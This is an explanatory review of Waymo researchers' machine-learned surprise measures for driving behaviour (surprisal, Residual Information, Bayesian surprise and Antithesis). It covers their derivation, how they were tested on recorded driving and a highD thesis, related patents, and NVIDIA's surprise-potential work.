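# Johan Engström and colleagues on measuring surprise with machine-learned behavior prediction models

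## Treating a trajectory prediction as a driver's expectation

In road safety research, surprise means a mismatch between what a road user does and what others on the road expected. For example, if a car cuts into the next lane without warning, the driver it cuts in front of expected it to stay in its lane and now has to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. If the car had signaled and waited for a gap before making the same lane change, few drivers would find it surprising, even if the car ended up just as close.

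*Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, published in May 2023 by Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, treats a neural network's forecast of what road users will do as a stand-in for a driver's expectation, and scores how far real behavior departs from it. All three worked at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. A self-driving car has to continually predict where the road users around it will go, and Waymo had spent years building neural networks that do this. They proposed using the scores to find dangerous events in recorded driving, to model how quickly people respond to those events, and to judge how predictably a human or a self-driving car behaves.

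### Expectation in the definitions of a conflict

Crashes are rare, so safety researchers also study traffic conflicts. The traditional definition of a conflict, which appears in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) technical report *Naturalistic driving studies* (2018), is purely geometric. Road users are in conflict if they come so close in time and space that a crash is imminent unless at least one of them takes evasive action.

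In 1980, Glauz and Migletz narrowed the definition of a traffic conflict to events in which one road user performs "some atypical or unusual action" that puts another in danger of a collision. The Federal Highway Administration's *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (1985) repeats their definition in full. To make this definition usable at the roadside, they and their colleagues at the Midwest Research Institute turned it into twelve basic types of conflict, each tied to the maneuver that sets it off. In the summer of 1982, observers counted these types at 46 intersections around Kansas City, identifying unusual actions by matching maneuvers to the list.

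ISO uses intention where Glauz and Migletz used unusualness. Under its "intentionality criterion," an event is a conflict only if at least one of the parties did not intend it. A near crash is a conflict of high urgency, in which avoiding a crash takes nearly the hardest braking or steering that the responding parties can manage. In one of the report's examples, a car and a cyclist narrowly miss each other at an intersection. This is a conflict if the driver was distracted and never noticed the cyclist, but not if each had seen the other and the driver chose to pass close behind, however small the gap.

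Some evidence also suggests that measuring abruptness adds information that measures of closeness miss. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Tageldin and Sayed, in which indicators of sudden evasive action identified pedestrian conflicts, and estimated their severity, better than traditional measures such as time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction). ISO can express urgency as the deceleration a driver needs divided by the maximum the vehicle can produce, but Dinparastdjadid and colleagues found that traffic safety research had no precise quantitative definition or computational model of surprise.

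### From expectation to probability

Engström and colleagues turned to cognitive science and neuroscience for a definition of surprise. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, a study of where people look while watching video, Itti and Baldi had named two things that any principled definition of surprise needs, uncertainty and subjectivity. An observer who can predict the world completely is never surprised, so there must be something the observer does not know, whether because events are random, information is missing or computing power is limited. Surprise also depends on the observer's expectations, so the same event can surprise one observer and not another, or surprise the same observer at one time but not another.

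These requirements lead to a probability distribution. An uncertain observer expects a range of possible outcomes, with more weight on some than on others. Because surprise is subjective, the weights have to be the observer's own, which may differ from the true frequencies of events. And since expectations shift as evidence arrives, the observer has a prior distribution before the new evidence and a posterior distribution after it. Itti and Baldi take these ideas from Bayesian probability theory, where a probability is a degree of belief and Bayes' theorem turns the prior into the posterior.

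Dinparastdjadid and colleagues adopt the same vocabulary. They use "belief" to mean a probability distribution over states of the world, which need not be a conscious thought. In their application, the state is a road user's position at a given moment. They call whatever produces an observer's beliefs a generative model. In a person, this is the brain's internal representation of the world, and in the paper it is a prediction model, a neural network trained on recorded traffic that outputs probabilities for where a road user will be at future moments. They could have used more abstract beliefs, such as whether a car will pass or yield, but chose position because the network already predicts it.

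### How the prediction model forms a belief

Engström and colleagues describe their network as an evolution of a Waymo model called MultiPath, with the encoder from a later one, Wayformer. They give few further details, so a reader has to learn how it works mainly from the papers on those two designs.

An encoder is the part of a network that condenses raw inputs into an internal summary. Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022), in *Wayformer*, feed theirs four kinds of information about each road user whose future they want to predict:

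- its own recent motion, including position, velocity and acceleration
- the same quantities for the road users closest to it
- the road layout, as short line segments with labels for their type
- the state of the nearest traffic lights

The encoder combines these through attention, in which the network learns how much each piece of input should affect how it processes every other piece. Earlier designs often gave each kind of input its own encoder. With a single encoder for all of them, a red light can directly affect how the network processes the speed of an approaching car. Nayakanti and colleagues found that this simpler design matched or beat the best published results on two standard forecasting benchmarks.

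The model's output follows a scheme from *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019), which separates two sources of uncertainty. Intent uncertainty concerns what a road user is trying to do, such as which lane a car is heading for. Control uncertainty concerns exactly how the road user will do it, such as how sharply the car will turn or how fast it will be going halfway through.

The network represents intent with a fixed set of template trajectories and gives each one a probability. Chai and colleagues obtained most of their templates by clustering recorded trajectories. (A successor, *MultiPath++* (2021), learns its templates during training, because most fixed ones fit any particular scene badly.) The network represents control by shifting each template to suit the scene and placing a two-dimensional bell curve, or Gaussian, at every future time step along it. The center of the curve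 is the most likely position on that path at that moment. Its width shows how far off the prediction might be, and it generally grows with time, since a car's position is much easier to predict half a second ahead than five seconds ahead.

A belief about one future moment comes from taking the bell curves for that moment, one from each path, multiplying each by the probability of its path, and adding them up:

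p(s) = w₁N₁(s) + w₂N₂(s) + … + wₖNₖ(s)

Here s is a position, N₁ to Nₖ are the bell curves on the k paths, and w₁ to wₖ are the probabilities of the paths, which sum to one. The result is a Gaussian mixture. Within a single forecast, the weights stay the same across time steps, while the bell curves move along their paths and change shape.

Suppose the network gives a car in the right lane a 95% chance of staying there and a 5% chance of moving left. Across the width of the road, the predicted distribution of the car's position two seconds later has a tall peak over the right lane and a low one over the left. If the car cuts into the left lane, its actual position falls under the low peak.

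A single broad bell curve cannot represent several distinct paths. Chai and colleagues showed this with an artificial three-way intersection, where simulated road users went left 30% of the time, took the middle path 50% of the time and went right 20% of the time. A network that could output only one trajectory predicted the average of all three, with an uncertainty that grew as the paths diverged. MultiPath recovered the separate paths and their probabilities. An averaged forecast can distort a measure of surprise by assigning high probability to the space between two paths, where nobody drives, and lower probability to the paths themselves.

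The network learns its probabilities from real traffic. Chai and colleagues trained MultiPath to assign the highest possible probability to the trajectories in recorded driving data. If cars in a certain kind of scene change lanes one time in twenty, a network that gives the lane change a probability of about 5% will score better in training than one that gives it 1% or 50%. The network therefore assigns high probability to behavior that is common in context, such as slowing for a red light, and low probability to rare behavior. The public Waymo dataset on which Nayakanti and colleagues trained Wayformer has 1.1 million examples drawn from about 103,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues state only that their own version learned by observing real-world traffic.

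A belief can also come from something simpler than a neural network. In *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Mao (2026) computes the same measures from a single bell curve centered on where a vehicle would be if it kept its present velocity. This forecast is far easier to build, but it does not account for roads or traffic lights, so a driver who brakes for a red light departs from it just as one who brakes for no visible reason does.

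### Two time settings and two directions

Every forecast has a time when the network makes it and a time it is about. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues control these with two settings, the history window h and the lookahead time z. The network generates the prior h seconds before the present, and the predictions being compared are for z seconds after the present.

They use these settings to make two comparisons. One compares a belief with an observation. The network predicts at time t−h where a car will be at time t, and the analyst checks that prediction against the car's actual position at t. The forecast from t−h also covers other future moments, but this comparison doesn't use them, so h is the only setting that matters here.

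The other comparison is between two beliefs about the same future moment, t+z. The network makes one prediction at t−h, the prior, and another at t, the posterior. The timeline below takes the present to be 10 seconds into a recording and uses the values from the authors' demonstration.

| Comparison | 8.0 s | 9.0 s | 10.0 s (now, t) | 10.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief against observation (h = 1 s) | | Network makes the prior, about 10.0 s | Car's position is observed | |
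| Belief against belief (h = 2 s, z = 0.2 s) | Network makes the prior, about 10.2 s | | Network makes the posterior, also about 10.2 s | Moment that both beliefs describe |

Predicting slightly beyond the present helps detect sudden changes early. When a driver brakes hard, the car's position hardly changes in the first instant, but the forecast of its position a little later changes at once. However, in the example above, the prior had to predict 2.2 seconds ahead and the posterior only 0.2 seconds, so the posterior will usually be much narrower even if the car has done nothing odd. This imbalance affects some ways of computing surprise less than others.

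The posterior here also differs from Itti and Baldi's. They use Bayes' theorem to revise beliefs about competing hypotheses, whereas Dinparastdjadid and colleagues run the network again on newer input and treat the new forecast as the posterior.

A driver who cuts in does something different from one who slams on the brakes, so Engström and colleagues compute surprise separately in two directions, using coordinates fixed to the vehicle's body. Lateral surprise concerns movement to the side, as in a sudden cut-in or an aborted lane change. Longitudinal surprise concerns movement forward or backward relative to the forecast, as when a car brakes or accelerates unexpectedly. Repeating the calculation at successive moments gives two signals over time, and a peak in either one shows when the surprising behavior happened and which kind it was. A car that changes lanes abruptly at a steady speed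 should show up mainly in the lateral signal.

### Whose expectation it is

This approach assumes that a network trained on traffic can stand in for a human driver's expectation. Dinparastdjadid said in an interview with James (2023), in *Waymo*, that modern machine learning has made it possible to develop prediction models that "can generate road user expectations."

Surprise must be defined relative to an observer's beliefs, but Itti and Baldi allow the observer to be a single synapse, an organism or a computer, so surprise relative to a network's beliefs is well defined. It measures a driver's surprise only to the extent that the driver's expectations match the network's predictions, and how closely they match is an empirical question.

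Waymo's researchers have addressed the gap partly through how they define surprise. In *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, Kusano, Scanlon, Engström and colleagues call the road user who first does something surprising the initiator, and the one who would have to react the responder. They define surprise from a third party's viewpoint, relative to a generative model that accurately reflects local traffic statistics, regardless of what either person felt. A cut-in therefore counts as surprising even if the responder was looking at a phone and never saw it, or had guessed it was coming.

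## Four ways to compute surprise

There are several ways to compute a surprise score from a prior, a posterior and a car's actual position. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) sorts 18 published definitions by how each one uses the observer's belief. Probabilistic mismatch measures use the prior probability of what happened. Belief mismatch measures compare the observer's whole belief before and after the new evidence. Observation mismatch measures reduce the prior to a single best guess and take the distance between that guess and the outcome. A single guess works poorly when a car may go left or right.

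Dinparastdjadid and colleagues use two probabilistic mismatch measures, surprisal and Residual Information, and two belief mismatch measures, Bayesian surprise and Antithesis. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise are standard measures. The researchers had trouble using them on traffic data, so they introduced Residual Information and Antithesis.

### Comparing an observation with the prior

Surprisal comes from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948:

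S(x) = −log P(x)

Here x is what happened, such as the car's position at time t, and P(x) is its probability under the prior. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An outcome with probability 1/2 scores 0.7 nats, and one with probability 1/20 scores 3.0.

One fault of surprisal is that even the most likely outcome scores above zero, unless the prior gave it a probability of 1. The mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished rarity from surprise in 1948. *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language* (Bunescu and Uduehi, 2022) retells an example in which a dealer gives a player one of more than 635 billion equally likely bridge hands. Every hand has a surprisal of about 27 nats, but none is surprising, because one of them had to come up.

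The other fault appears when outcomes are continuous. The probability that a car will be at exactly 0.9 m is zero, so an analyst has to divide the road into bins and use the probability of the bin that the car lands in. For a small bin of width ε, this is about p(x) × ε, where p(x) is the probability density, the height of the prior's curve at x. Surprisal is then about −log p(x) − log ε, so every tenfold cut in bin width adds 2.3 nats, without limit, for the same car position. Using the density alone doesn't solve the problem, because its value depends on the unit of length. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the most likely position scores −0.3 in meters and 0.9 in feet.

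Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso (2004), in *Modeling Forms of Surprise in Artificial Agents*, had already looked for a formula that matches how surprised people say they are. They gave ten participants 20 short scenarios about elections and sports games, and asked how likely each outcome was and how much it would surprise them. The participants felt no surprise when the likeliest outcome occurred. This was true even of a candidate with a 40% chance, if nobody else had a better one. Of the formulas that Macedo and colleagues compared with the ratings, the one they called S8 fit best:

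S8(x) = log₂(1 + P(max) − P(x))

P(max) is the probability of the most likely outcome. If that outcome occurs, the difference P(max) − P(x) is zero, and so is the score. The score's average correlation with the participants' ratings was 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the difference alone.

This is good evidence that surprise should start at zero, but weaker evidence for S8 itself. Macedo and colleagues arrived at the formula after seeing the same ratings, and they left surprisal out of the numerical comparison because it is on a different scale from the ratings. S8 also still needs bins, and as the bins shrink, both probabilities approach zero and so does the score, whatever the car does. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues add that the formula has no apparent meaning in information theory.

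Their own measure, Residual Information, is the surprisal of what happened minus the surprisal of the likeliest outcome:

R(x) = log P(max) − log P(x) = log( P(max) / P(x) )

The most likely outcome scores zero, as in S8. With small bins, each probability is a density times the same ε, which cancels out of the ratio, so the formula works directly on densities, without bins.

For a single bell curve, Residual Information is half the squared distance from the center to the observation, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the prior for a car's lateral position is centered on 0 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the car's observed position is 0.9 m. That is three standard deviations from the center, so the score is 9/2, or 4.5 nats.

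| Score | 0.1 m bins | 0.01 m bins |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, car at 0.9 m | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Surprisal, car at 0 m, exactly as predicted | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| S8, car at 0.9 m | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Residual Information, car at 0.9 m | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If the standard deviation had been 0.9 m, the same position would be only one standard deviation from the center, and Residual Information would drop to 0.5. A deviation from a vague forecast should count for less than the same deviation from a confident one, and Dinparastdjadid and colleagues write that all their measures have this property. Surprisal has it only for large deviations. With 0.1 m bins, a car at 0.3 m scores 2.5 under the narrow forecast and 3.2 under the wide one, because widening the forecast makes outcomes near its center less probable and so raises their surprisal.

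For a given prior, surprisal, S8 and Residual Information rank the possible outcomes in the same order, because each score rises as P(x) falls. Their rankings can differ only when the prior changes. In recorded driving, the network makes a new forecast, and so a new prior, at every step. Surprisal can therefore rise or fall just because the forecast has become more or less certain.

Residual Information doesn't quite fit the taxonomy. Modirshanechi and colleagues define a probabilistic mismatch measure as one that depends on the belief only through the probability of what happened, but Residual Information also depends on the height of the prior's peak. Bunescu and Uduehi had published the same formula in December 2022, five months before the Waymo paper, as the "Mode ER gap" (for expectation and realization). They used it with a language model's word probabilities to look for humor and fresh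 metaphors in text. Despite its better theoretical properties, it did slightly worse than plain surprisal. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher for better detectors, was 44.1% for the Mode ER gap and 46.2% for surprisal on humor, and 35.9% and 38.2% on metaphor. Bunescu and Uduehi suspected that the language model's probabilities were poorly calibrated. Words are discrete, so text doesn't have the bin problem, which is a large part of the case for using Residual Information on the road.

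### Comparing two beliefs

An unlikely observation does not always change what an observer thinks. Itti and Baldi give the example of a screen filled with randomly colored pixels. Every frame is wildly improbable, but after a moment a viewer learns nothing from the next one. They therefore measure surprise by how far the observer's beliefs move, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

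B = ∫ p₁(x) log( p₁(x) / p₀(x) ) dx

Here p₀ is the prior density, p₁ is the posterior density, and the integral runs over all positions x. The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio p₁/p₀ at each position, then averages these logarithms, weighted by p₁. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, describe the result as the amount of information needed to turn the prior into the posterior. It is zero if the prior and posterior are identical.

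The result depends on the order of the two beliefs. Itti and Baldi weight by the posterior, as do Dinparastdjadid and colleagues, while Modirshanechi and colleagues weight by the prior. When a bell curve narrows to half its width without moving, weighting by the posterior gives 0.32 nats and weighting by the prior gives 0.81.

The Waymo version compares predicted positions instead of hypotheses, so in the taxonomy it is closer to "postdictive surprise." Kolossa and colleagues proposed that measure in 2015 to quantify the change in an observer's predictions of what they will observe.

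Bayesian surprise is almost never zero on the road, because the posterior is nearly always narrower than the prior. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues call this mode-narrowing (a mode is a peak in the distribution). A belief can also change through mode-removal, when evidence rules out one of several plausible outcomes. Their example is a car on a highway with its turn signal on. The driver may be about to change lanes, or may have forgotten to turn the signal off. Neither would be surprising, but once it becomes clear which is true, the evidence rules out half of the prior and Bayesian surprise jumps.

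### Counting only unexpected outcomes

Antithesis uses the same integral but includes only the positions x that meet two conditions:

- **Outside expectations:** log p₀(x) is below the average of log p₀ under the prior.
- **Increased belief:** p₁(x) is greater than p₀(x).

The first condition selects positions that were unlikely under the prior, and the second selects those that have since become more likely. A program can draw random positions from the posterior, discard those that fail either condition, and add up the contributions of the rest.

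The average in the first condition is the negative of the prior's entropy, a standard measure of its uncertainty. A position is therefore outside expectations if its surprisal exceeds the entropy. Bunescu and Uduehi recount that the statistician I. J. Good proposed the difference between surprisal and entropy as a measure of surprise in 1956. Any dependence on bin size cancels out of this difference, as it does in Residual Information.

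For a bell curve, positions more than one standard deviation from the center count as unexpected. Suppose the prior is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the posterior has the same center but a standard deviation of 0.5, the positions that become more likely all lie within 0.68 of the center. None of them was unexpected, so Antithesis is zero, while Bayesian surprise is 0.32. If the posterior's center also moves to 3, the positions that become more likely run from about 1.9 to 6.1. All of these were unexpected, and both measures are about 4.8.

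In the turn-signal case, the prior has two equally likely paths, represented by bell curves of the same width that are too far apart to overlap. The lower two rows of the table show what happens when one path drops out.

| Change in the forecast | Bayesian surprise | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|
| One path, narrows to half its width | 0.32 | 0 |
| One path, narrows to half its width and moves by three prior standard deviations | 4.8 | 4.8 |
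| Two paths, one drops out and the other narrows to half its width | 1.01 | 0 |
| Two paths, one drops out and the other keeps its width | 0.69 | 0.22 |

In the last row, Antithesis is not quite zero because when one path drops out, the density doubles everywhere along the other, including in the outer parts of its bell curve, which were outside expectations. Antithesis filters out mode removal completely only if the remaining path narrows enough at the same time. This usually happens on the road, since the posterior predicts less far ahead.

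The next table sets out the properties of all five formulas.

| Measure | Compares | Zero when | Effect of ever smaller bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Observation with prior | The prior was certain of what happened | Grows without limit |
| S8 | Observation with prior | The likeliest outcome happens | Shrinks to zero |
| Residual Information | Observation with prior | The likeliest outcome happens | Settles at a fixed value |
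| Bayesian surprise | Posterior with prior | The two beliefs are identical | Settles at a fixed value |
| Antithesis | Posterior with prior | No unexpected outcome has become likelier | Settles at a fixed value |

### Where the definitions come under strain

Some difficulties follow from the formulas alone. One arises when the prior has no peak. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) imagine a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Every throw has high surprisal but zero Residual Information. They consider zero the right answer, since nobody learns anything from where the dart lands.

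Antithesis is zero here too, whatever the posterior, because no spot on the board has a below-average density. If a network predicts that a car is equally likely to be anywhere along a 10-meter stretch, and new evidence narrows this to a single meter, Bayesian surprise is 2.3 nats and Antithesis is zero. This is defensible, because an observer with no expectations cannot have them violated. But it also means that a poor prediction model that spreads its probabilities too widely will make dangerous maneuvers look unsurprising.

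Wang and colleagues object that Residual Information presumes an "omniscient oracle," because someone has to know the probability of the most likely outcome. This would be a serious problem if the measure required the true probabilities of events, but it requires only the observer's. A program can find the highest point of a Gaussian mixture with a simple search.

Wang and colleagues object to Bayesian surprise because, once an observer has seen a lot of data, even a remarkable new observation hardly shifts the posterior. This problem applies to an observer whose beliefs about fixed hypotheses build up over time. The Waymo version avoids it by making a new forecast from recent motion at every step. Wang and colleagues are mainly interested in machines that run their own experiments, and they instead track mutual information, which is how much knowing a system's inputs reduces uncertainty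 about its outputs. Their method measures what a series of observations adds to the machine's understanding, whereas scoring a sudden cut-in requires measuring surprise at a single moment.

Residual Information works less well when the prior's peaks differ in width. Suppose a car at a stop line is equally likely to stay put or to pull away. If it stays, the network predicts its position with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If it pulls away, the standard deviation is 1 m, around a point several meters ahead. The second bell curve is ten times as wide, so its peak is a tenth as high. A car that pulls away and ends up exactly at the center of that curve scores log 10, or 2.3 nats, even though the network gave pulling away a 50% chance. A lane change with a probability of 5% scores 2.9 nats if both paths have the same width. If the belief were about the two actions instead of positions, pulling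 away would score zero.

The same prior also makes the "outside expectations" condition ineffective, because the narrow peak raises the average of log p₀ above its value at every position on the wide path. If the updated forecast has the car pulling away, and that path keeps its width, Antithesis is 0.69, the same as Bayesian surprise. If the car stays put, Antithesis is about 0.05. Antithesis can therefore discount the resolution of an open question, as in the turn-signal case, only when the competing paths are about equally uncertain.

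Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe their definition of "unexpected" as loose and suggest that users could adjust the cutoff to make the measure more or less sensitive. The present rule is broad: almost a third of the outcomes that a bell-shaped prior predicts count as unexpected. Moving the cutoff can change the result considerably. With the standard prior from before, and a posterior centered on 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, Antithesis is about 1.5 nats. It would be about 0.3 nats if a position had to be two standard deviations from the prior mean, instead of one, to count as unexpected.

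## What the measures detect in recorded driving

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tried all four measures on two events chosen from recordings by Waymo's cars. In the first, a car suddenly cuts in front of the vehicle to its left. In the second, a car stops abruptly partway through a right turn, forcing the vehicle behind it to react. They expected the signals to peak about 5 seconds into the first recording and about 5.5 seconds into the second.

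### Two events from Waymo's logs

The settings were the same as in the earlier timeline, with h = 1 second for surprisal and Residual Information, and h = 2 seconds and z = 0.2 seconds for Bayesian surprise and Antithesis. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues published the signals as plots and described them only in general terms. They present the plots as showing that the method detects surprising behavior, but most of the differences they describe between the measures are in the uneventful parts of the recordings. Surprisal stayed above zero when nothing unusual was happening, most visibly in the braking event. Antithesis was at zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as the researchers had intended.

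Engström and colleagues also write that comparing two beliefs reveals some maneuvers, such as hard braking, earlier than comparing a belief with an observation. This is plausible, but the plots are weak evidence for it because Bayesian surprise and Antithesis used a history window twice as long as the other two measures did. The team's tests of Antithesis showed that a longer window makes the peak start earlier. Running all four measures with the same window would separate the effect of window length from the effect of comparing two beliefs.

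Those tests varied one setting at a time. Shorter history windows gave lower peaks in both events, because a prior from half a second ago is closer to the posterior than one from two seconds ago. Lookahead time had no consistent effect. A value of 0.2 seconds gave the highest peak for the cut-in but the lowest for the braking car, where 1 second worked best. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues think the best value depends on the vehicle and the maneuver, and suggest a longer lookahead for large trucks, which respond slowly. Researchers could easily find settings that suit a chosen example, so a fair test would have to fix the settings in advance.

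The two events were chosen because they were surprising, so they cannot show how well the measures would work on ordinary driving. The paper does not report what share of surprising maneuvers each measure would detect, or its rate of false alarms. It also does not compare the scores with people's ratings of how surprising the events were, the kind of comparison Macedo and colleagues had made with written scenarios.

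### Requiring surprise as well as closeness

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues propose using surprise measures to find traffic conflicts. Measures of closeness flag many harmless events, because people often drive close to each other on purpose. For instance, a driver who is overtaking may have a short time to collision with the car ahead before pulling out. If an event had to be both close and surprising to count as a conflict, a search of recorded driving should return fewer harmless events.

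The paper claims only that combining the two kinds of measure would "potentially" reduce false detections, and notes that nobody had yet tried it. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute two months later, Dinparastdjadid wrote that the combination "can accurately identify conflicts," but added no new results. The extra condition could also remove real conflicts. Suppose a driver follows too closely and nearly hits the car ahead when it slows for a red light. The network predicts that cars will slow for red lights, so this near-crash might score low on surprise.

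### A test on German highways

Mao compared surprise with closeness on a much larger scale, using highD, a set of vehicle tracks from drone footage of German highways. Its 60 recordings total 16.7 hours and cover 110,516 vehicles and 13,949 lane changes. Mao's prior is the constant-velocity bell curve described earlier, not a learned prediction model. Mao set its width by measuring how far vehicles strayed from a constant velocity during steady driving. The main analysis used h = 1 second and z = 0.2 seconds.

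The headway method flagged a cut-in if time headway, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed of the one behind, fell to 3 seconds or less after the lane change. This is a generous limit, since common advice is to stay two or three seconds behind the car ahead. The surprise method flagged a cut-in if Residual Information rose above its 95th percentile for ordinary car-following and either Bayesian surprise or Antithesis did too. (An appendix gives a slightly different rule, which in some cases uses the 99th percentile for Residual Information.) Both methods covered only lane changes that put a car in front of a faster one.

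The headway method flagged 1,216 events and the surprise method flagged 950. Of the 1,225 distinct events, both methods flagged 941, or 77%. Mao takes this as a sign that many risky cut-ins are both close and unexpected.

The filters make this agreement less impressive. Of the 4,026 lane changes that reached the surprise test, 3,396 (84%) passed. The test is easy to pass because it compares the highest score in a six-second window with a level that one frame in twenty exceeds in ordinary driving. A lane change also departs from a constant-velocity forecast almost by definition. The surprise test therefore did little to separate startling lane changes from routine ones.

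Only nine events were flagged for surprise alone, partly because the surprise method also discarded any cut-in that left a gap of more than 100 meters. At the average speed in the data, about 101 km/h, that gap is a headway of 3.6 seconds, not far above the headway method's limit of 3 seconds. This left few events that the surprise method could flag and the headway method would miss. The nine events had minimum headways between 3.007 and 3.773 seconds. Bayesian surprise gave the strongest response in seven of them, peaking at 3.3 to 9.7 times its threshold. Antithesis was strongest in the other two, at 1.4 and 1.9 times its threshold. Mao describes the nine as unusual behavior without immediate danger, not as conflicts that the headway method should have caught.

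The 275 events that only the headway method flagged matter more for Waymo's proposal, because a surprise condition would remove them. If most were harmless, the condition would be useful. Mao labeled a sample of events by hand but does not report the labels for this group separately.

### How the labels favored headway

Mao used the labeled sample to test how well each score ranked critical cut-ins above non-critical ones. The sample included events from both methods as well as negative examples, and Mao judged each from a plot of the vehicles' paths. The summary statistic is average precision. Precision is the share of flagged events that are critical, and average precision combines its values as the cutoff loosens until every critical event has been found. An average precision of 1 means that every critical event ranked above every non-critical one.

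| Score | Median in ordinary car-following | 95th percentile in ordinary car-following | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | not applicable | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Antithesis | 1.15 | 5.53 | 0.949 |
| Bayesian surprise | 1.74 | 6.02 | 0.912 |
| Residual Information | 0.63 | 2.64 | 0.781 |

Headway ranked first, but the labels favored it because they also depended on following distance. Mao counted an event as critical if it created a close-following situation, even if no crash was imminent. In one borderline case that Mao labeled critical, the minimum headway was 2.718 seconds, which Mao describes as just inside the "3.0 s criticality boundary," the same limit that the headway method used. The result does not show that headway is better at finding danger in general, and Mao says that it should not be treated as the only correct definition of a risky cut-in.

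Comparing the surprise measures with one another is more informative, since none of them measures headway. Antithesis did best. Its highest-scoring events were all critical until it had found about 42% of the critical events, and its precision stayed near 98% until it had found about 74%. Bayesian surprise began almost as well, but its precision then fell to about 90%. The precision of Residual Information dropped to about 91% almost at once. These results fit the idea that a change in the forecast matters more than a departure from it.

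Even so, the absolute values are hard to interpret. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of critical events in the sample, and the thesis gives neither that share nor the sample size. If three-quarters of the events were critical, 0.781 would be barely better than chance. The labels also come from a single review that no second person checked.

Antithesis was also higher in ordinary driving than its design suggests, with a median of 1.15. The Waymo version counts a wide range of positions as "unexpected", and Mao's version counts an even wider range, because its cutoff uses the average of the prior's probabilities instead of the average of their logarithms. Small deviations in normal car-following can therefore count as unexpected.

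Mao also varied the time settings. Lengthening the history window from 0.5 to 1 second improved Residual Information and surprisal, but a further increase to 2 seconds added little. Bayesian surprise and Antithesis changed only slightly. Lookahead times of 0.2, 1 and 2 seconds gave similar results, which is reassuring after the mixed results from Waymo's two events. But Mao's forecast doesn't account for lanes or a driver's likely intentions, so these results are weak evidence of how well the measures would work with Waymo's network.

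### Scoring how predictably a car drives

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues also propose using surprise to evaluate both human and automated driving. Driving schools teach people to be predictable, and research on automation links predictability to trust. If a car's movements often score as surprising under a network trained on normal traffic, they are likely to surprise the people around it too. Engineers could compute these scores from recordings during development, or a self-driving car could compute them on the road.

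Dinparastdjadid told James in 2023 that "Drivership," Waymo's framework for good driving, includes the principle that self-driving cars shouldn't surprise other road users, and that the new metrics would help the company measure and reduce such surprise. In an *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo Conference interview* with Iggulden (2024), Dinparastdjadid listed "Surprise" among Waymo's behavior reference models, which are benchmarks for proper driving and can flag poor driving in existing data. Waymo was also leading work on a recommended practice for such models at SAE, an engineering standards body.

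In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a reference driver called ReD, which treats human driving as an effort to minimize surprise. ReD simulates how a careful, competent person would avoid a collision, and Waymo compares its cars with the simulation. ReD does not score how surprising a car's driving is to others. None of these statements gives a surprise score for a Waymo car or a human driver.

Waymo has also sought patents on the idea. Its application, *Assessing Surprise for Autonomous Vehicles* (Supeene, Dinparastdjadid and Engstrom, 2024), describes computing a surprise metric from the residual information between a road user's predicted and actual states. Waymo filed it in December 2023, and the US patent office published it in June 2024. The application was still under examination as of April 2026, according to Prosecution Insights (*Assessing Surprise for Autonomous Vehicles*), which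 lists a first, non-final office action under the sections of patent law on eligibility, novelty and adequate description.

An older Waymo patent with the same title, *Assessing surprise for autonomous vehicles* (2022), covers using surprise to control a self-driving car. The car's software forecasts how an observer would expect the car to behave and compares this with a forecast that accounts for the car's planned path. Waymo filed for the patent in May 2019, four years before the paper came out.

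A surprise score does not measure how well a car drives. A car that swerves to avoid a child will score high, correctly, because the swerve may startle other drivers, but the score should not count against the car. The network also learns people's bad habits, so if most drivers roll through a certain stop sign, a car that comes to a full stop there may look surprising. A predictability score would therefore need to be used alongside measures of safety and compliance with the law.

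### Surprise that could have happened

*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025), by Ding, Veer and colleagues at NVIDIA, Stanford and the University of Washington, uses similar prediction models to measure how much road users affect one another. The team wanted to find recordings with such interaction because most recorded driving is uneventful and makes for an easy test of a self-driving car. They estimate that fewer than 10% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, involve significant interaction.

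Their method asks how much other road users would change course if one vehicle had behaved differently:

S(ξ) = D( F(ξ), F(G(ξ)) )

Here ξ is the recorded scene, G is a procedure that edits it, F is a prediction model that forecasts everyone's movements, and D is a distance between the two forecasts. Ding and colleagues tried several edits, such as removing a vehicle or assuming it would keep a constant velocity. The best edit replaced the vehicle's recent motion with short segments of driving from elsewhere in the data, such as a left turn or a lane change. They kept only segments that stayed on the road and caused no collision. In their most successful version, both forecasts came from edited scenes, and D was the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one forecast into the other.

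To check the scores, Engström and colleagues asked five annotators to compare 1,000 pairs of scenarios each and choose the more interactive scenario in every pair. They then trained a reward model, a network that learns to imitate such choices, and used it to rank every scenario in the validation set. The rank correlation between this ranking and surprise potential was above 0.82, where 1 would mean identical order. For simple rules, including time to collision and distance to the nearest road user, the correlation was below 0.3. This is good evidence that surprise potential tracks people's idea of interaction, although the correlation is with a model of the annotators' choices, not the choices themselves. Most of the false positives came from instability in the prediction model, whose forecasts could change sharply after a small edit.

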